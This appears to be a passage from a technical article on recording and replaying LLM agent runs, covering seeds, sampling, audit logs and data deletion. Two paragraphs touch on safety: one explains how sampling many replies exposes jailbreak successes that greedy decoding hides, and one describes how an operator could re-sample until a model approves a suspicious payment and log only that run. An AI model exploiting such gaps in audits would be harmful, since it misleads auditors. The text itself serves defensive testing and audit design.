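A fuel limit does restrict what a program can compute, because whatever the budget, some inputs will need more.

In return, the operator knows that the program's own computation will end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A program with limited fuel must stop, because each step uses some of a finite supply. The harness can grant more fuel when the supply runs out and log the decision, which keeps the run replayable. But if the harness always grants more, the program may run forever.

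### Recording a task once and running it without the model

A company can avoid most of these costs by using the model once, to work out how to do a task, and then running the result as a fixed program. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which does this for periodic tasks. In the paper's example, an agent logs the weather in Beijing every half hour. On the first run, the model gets the current time, calls a weather program and writes the result to a file. The engine records these tool calls and replaces the parts that will change, such as the date and the weather report, with placeholders. On later runs, the engine repeats the steps with fresh values, without calling the model.

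Wang and colleagues call this deterministic replay, but it runs the tools live instead of replaying a past run. Their proof of "replay determinism" covers the number and order of the steps, but the weather, and therefore the text in the file, can differ each time.

In 100 repetitions of one task, the engine called the same tools in the same order every time. The average time for the weather task fell from 7.82 seconds to 0.90. Wang and colleagues also calculate that the engine uses 93% to 99.98% fewer tokens per month, depending on how often the task runs. They allow 500 tokens for each ordinary run and 1,050 for the single recorded one, so a daily task needs 1,050 tokens a month instead of 15,000.

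The 99% success rate in the paper's title has much less support. The paper has no table of measured success rates. Its mathematical model assumes that if the first run succeeds, every later run will too, unless the infrastructure fails. A weather service that changed its report format would break that assumption, and the engine doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense.

The engine also can't make decisions, because its recorded programs have no branches. If it recorded the invoice agent paying a valid invoice, the program would look up the purchase order and the bank account, then pay regardless of what the lookups returned. The payment tool itself would have to check for and refuse invalid payments. The engine rejects recordings that edit an existing file by searching for a passage of text, since the passage may be different next time. It also rejects recordings whose results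 contain certain error words, but it permanently keeps a poor first run if the results contain none of those words.

This tradeoff is sensible for stable chores such as health checks and routine reports. For tasks that require decisions, a company could have the model write an ordinary program with branches, which people can review and test before it runs. Either way, the agent loses the ability to handle cases nobody anticipated, which is often the reason for using a language model.

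### The case for randomness

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making language models deterministic hides much of what they can do. A model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, shows only one of them. That reply may be wrong even if most of the model's other likely replies are right. The paper compares greedy decoding with methods that sample several replies and either take a vote or pick the best.

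In one experiment, models classified the sentiment and sarcasm of online reviews and comments. Taking a vote among 16 samples raised most models' accuracy by 8 to 22 percentage points compared with using one greedy answer. The strongest model, LLaMA-3 70B, gained less, about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

In another test, models summarised news articles according to detailed instructions. Choosing the best of eight summaries raised the success rate of Mixtral-8×22B from 49% to 68%. However, the selection used the same scores that defined success, and one of them compared each summary with a human-written reference, which an agent doing real work would not have.

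The argument about safety testing is stronger. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability $q$, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1%, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 16 samples is about 15%. A tester who looks only at the greedy reply may see no harm. Joshi and colleagues report that 6% of attacks on LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded with greedy decoding, while 32% produced at least one harmful reply in eight samples. The formula is sound, but those figures should be read with caution. The table's caption describes them as results of "our simulations", and a chart of accuracy against the number of samples is still labelled "Placeholder".

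The experiments also give the sampling methods 8 to 16 times as much computation as greedy decoding. Variety does matter, since repeating a greedy request 16 times would add nothing, but a company would have to pay for the extra replies. All the models tested are at least a generation old.

### Recorded seeds

These experiments are a case against greedy decoding but not against replay, because a model can sample and still be repeatable. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism as requiring a decoder that doesn't sample, but according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, seeds let a user get several "diverse but reproducible responses". An agent could send its question with 16 different seeds and take a vote, and an auditor could later recompute all 16 replies. A safety tester could try thousands of seeds and give the developer the one that produced a harmful reply. Joshi and colleagues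 do accept deterministic modes for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

Saving a seed is not always enough, though. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment in which agents write code to operate apps such as Gmail and Spotify. They reran the agents' recorded code without the language model and compared the printed output, database changes and test results with the originals.

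With the seed set once at the start, 42 of the 71 runs matched on every check, and 68 did when it was reset before each interaction. Most of the difference came from logging in. AppWorld's login code draws a token's expiry time at random, so each login can change the token and also advances the random number generator. Of the 30 runs with more than one login request, 1 matched with a starting seed and 27 matched with repeated resets. The other 41 runs matched either way.

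Many of the mismatches did not affect the outcome. In 25 runs, the first difference in the printed text was a token's expiry, and 24 of those runs still produced the same database changes and test results as the recording. In four other runs, the printed text matched the recording but the databases did not.

One run with 20 login calls passed every check under both methods, even though the starting seed produced 20 different tokens and the repeated resets produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. When the tokens were different, the first one still worked and the code added a row to a playlist table. The request failed when the tokens were identical, because logging out had cancelled the first one too. This is a single case in an old version of AppWorld, but it shows why a recorder has to save the generator's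 current state, or the numbers it produced, as well as the seed.

Seeds also become less useful when a developer changes the code. If the new invoice harness draws one extra random number before choosing a payment reference, every later draw shifts by one. The developer can limit the shift by giving each step its own generator, with a seed derived from the run and the step. Seeds can't make a hosted model's output repeatable if the provider doesn't support them or the model's arithmetic varies between runs.

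A more radical objection is that randomness is valuable only if nobody can repeat it. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues suggest in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that unrepeatable computation may be a basis for real novelty and for agency. They compare it to living organisms, which cannot restart from a saved copy. Recording a seed would remove the property they value by making the computation repeatable.

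Karelin and colleagues report no experiments, but they propose a test. If removing randomness doesn't affect a system's behavior, the randomness had no constructive role. The evidence so far suggests that this is true of rounding differences. In the earlier experiment on school mathematics problems, the model's overall accuracy barely changed with server load, and making the arithmetic match exactly improved training. Those results concern mathematics and don't settle whether unrepeatability matters for creativity. Karelin and colleagues also accept that irregular behavior makes auditing harder in fields such as finance.

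### Unpredictability as a defence

Randomness can protect a system from people who study it. Suppose the invoice agent sends one invoice in 20 to a person for review. If it picks every twentieth invoice, a fraudster who works out the pattern can avoid review. If it picks at random, any fraudulent invoice has a 5% chance of reaching a person.

This protection is compatible with replay as long as the random choice stays secret until the agent has acted. The recorder can save the choice for the auditor to see afterwards. Similarly, operating systems often load programs at random memory addresses to make attacks harder. When rr replays a program, it replaces the layout the system has just chosen with the recorded one.

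The company then has to keep the seed secret, because anyone who learns it in advance can predict the reviews. An operator who can choose the seed could also misuse it. If the model has a 5% chance of answering "Pay" to a suspicious invoice, the operator needs about 20 attempts on average to get that answer, and can log only that run. To prevent this, the operator could choose a long random master seed, give the auditor its hash before any invoices arrive, and derive each run's seed from the master seed by a fixed rule. The auditor would later check the revealed master seed against the hash.

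Randomness gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. An invoice with a 10% chance of passing a random check has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A failed attempt has to carry a penalty, such as blocking the supplier after a rejected invoice.

### Storing the record

O'Callahan and colleagues say that storing recordings has not been a concern for rr's users, but *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes rr's logs as "quite large". It proposes recording only thread scheduling and the messages between threads.

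The storage that recordings need depends largely on how long the company keeps them. A developer can delete a recording after fixing the bug. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. In that time, an agent that was busy all day would fill about 12 terabytes at the rate rr recorded the Firefox tests.

Recording only model and tool calls takes much less space. Chronicle stored at most 1.44 KB per call, though its test agents took only three short steps. Long runs can use far more because each prompt usually repeats everything that came before. If every step adds $c$ kilobytes to the prompt and the recorder saves each prompt in full, $n$ steps need

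$$c\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

kilobytes. With 4 KB per step and 200 steps, that is about 80 MB. Saving only the new text at each step would take 0.8 MB, and the harness could rebuild the full prompts during replay.

### Redaction that breaks the replay

A replay log is a copy of everything the agent read, which makes it attractive to thieves. The invoice agent's log could include bank details, employees' names and the credentials for the payment service. Chawla and Koul warn that recordings may contain secrets or personal data, so Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything.

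Removing a value from the recording can change what the program does during replay. Suppose the invoice gave one bank account and the supplier register gave another, so the harness refused to pay. If the recorder replaced both numbers with "ACCOUNT", they would match during replay and the harness would try to send the payment. Replacing 20 different login tokens with one placeholder would also hide the difference that Liu and Lu found.

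A better method is to give each distinct value its own substitute, so that code checking whether two account numbers match still gets the same result. The substitutes can still break code that checks an account number's format, sorts suppliers by name or measures the length of a prompt. The altered prompts also no longer match their original hashes, and a model that reads them may give a different answer.

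For an exact replay, the company has to keep the original values, but it can encrypt them and give the key only to auditors. Credentials are easier to leave out because a replay doesn't contact the bank. The recorder can sit between the harness and a separate component that adds the password to each request, so the harness never reads the password.

Logs can also reveal how a company does its work. *RedAct* (2026) studied what outsiders can learn from published records of agents' actions, using 75 long tasks and 154 procedures that the agents had followed. It proposes rewriting selected parts of a record and adding a hidden watermark. In its tests, this made the procedures harder to copy while keeping the evidence that automatic checkers needed. A rewritten record may be enough to check the result, but an auditor would still need the original for a bit-for-bit replay.

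### Deleting personal data

Keeping original values can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to keep data that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires. It also gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, with exceptions such as when another law requires the company to keep the data or the company needs it for a legal claim. A self-employed supplier's bank account number is personal data, so the company needs a reason to keep it in a log for years.

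The company can delete the account number and still show that nobody has altered the rest of the log. In the hash chain that accountable virtual machines use, each link depends on a hash of the entry's content rather than on the content itself, so the company can delete the register's reply and keep its hash. But an account number is short enough that someone could hash every plausible number until one matched. To prevent this, the recorder should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and the company should delete that value along with the entry.

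Alternatively, the recorder can encrypt each supplier's data with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted text. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if the recorder has found every place the data appears. The supplier's name may be in the invoice, the register's reply, the second prompt and the model's answer.

Whichever method the company uses, the replay will stop at the first missing input. An auditor could still check earlier steps and read what remains of the later ones, but could no longer show that the code would have sent the same payment.

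Deletion is hardest for recordings of a whole program or machine. A snapshot of memory can contain fragments of many people's data, and removing an input from the middle of the log can change what the program does from that point on when it is replayed. To erase one supplier's data, the company may have to delete the entire recording, including the runs in which it paid other suppliers.
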